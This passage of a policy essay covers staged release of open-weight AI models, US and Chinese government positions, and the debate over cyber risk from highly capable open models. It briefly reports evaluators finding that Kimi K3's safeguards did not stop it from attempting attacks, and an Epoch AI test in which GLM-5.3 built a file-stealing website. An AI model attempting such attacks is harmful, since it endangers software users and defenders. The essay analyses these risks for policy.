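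Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K3. It released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their findings on 23 July, among them that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. That left four days to respond, which is enough time to warn defenders but hardly enough to retrain a model or repair much software. A longer first stage would be more useful, but only if the developer would change its plans when the tests go badly.

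Another possible stage is to give the weights only to approved people, but this restriction can fail quickly. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 1 as an example of how hard such limits are to enforce. Meta restricted access to the weights in 2023, but they soon became public. A developer that wants to be able to stop a release therefore has to keep the weights on computers it controls.

### What governments, developers and critics want

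The US government has so far not restricted open-weight models that are already published. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary system in which developers work with the government before releasing their most advanced models (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the resulting framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release.

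That could change. In July, Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported that an official had left open the possibility of action over Chinese models in particular. In August, the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering bringing open-weight models into the system.

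China's government hasn't settled the matter either. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping said that countries should encourage open source, which some observers took as full support for publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the same speech called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and concludes that the government wants both but hasn't yet decided how to balance them. Meanwhile, Chinese companies have continued to publish some of the most capable open-weight models.

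*Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance asked US lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to these models, citing lower costs across many industries. Its members have a commercial interest in cheap models, but that doesn't mean the savings aren't real.

Critics are more worried about misuse. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Lopez Conte (2026) argues that policy has not kept up with the risk of open models spreading to malicious groups. AISI takes a middle position. It lists the benefits of open-weight models but calls the risk from highly capable ones "persistent and irreversible", and it advises organisations to improve their defences in the few months before models that capable can be downloaded.

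The sharpest disagreement is whether highly capable open models will cause a disaster or a difficult period of repairs. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that the spread of such abilities could have severe effects. Lambert (2026) recalls in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* having argued a few weeks earlier that publishing Mythos would have been more or less fine. Lambert's main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had visibly changed in the month after its release.

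In October, companies disclosed a wave of serious software flaws. Lambert largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and disruptive period. Lambert also mentioned a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to attract visitors, so finding a flaw is not enough to carry out a crime. But one month without a visible disaster is weak evidence of safety, particularly when private use is hard to observe.

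The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends matching precautions to the model, with the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones. That threshold seems too high. Kimi K3 was well below the leading closed models but better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model that AISI and CAISI had tested. Criminals can also use a downloaded copy without a provider monitoring them. A better rule would require thorough testing whenever a model clearly surpasses what people can already download.

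Any such rule will have limited reach if only one country adopts it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after a release if they apply at the right points in the supply chain. But the American system relies on companies wanting good relations with the US government, and a source told Axios that China "doesn't care about that". If only American developers held back their weights, criminals could still download the next model from Z.ai or Moonshot AI.
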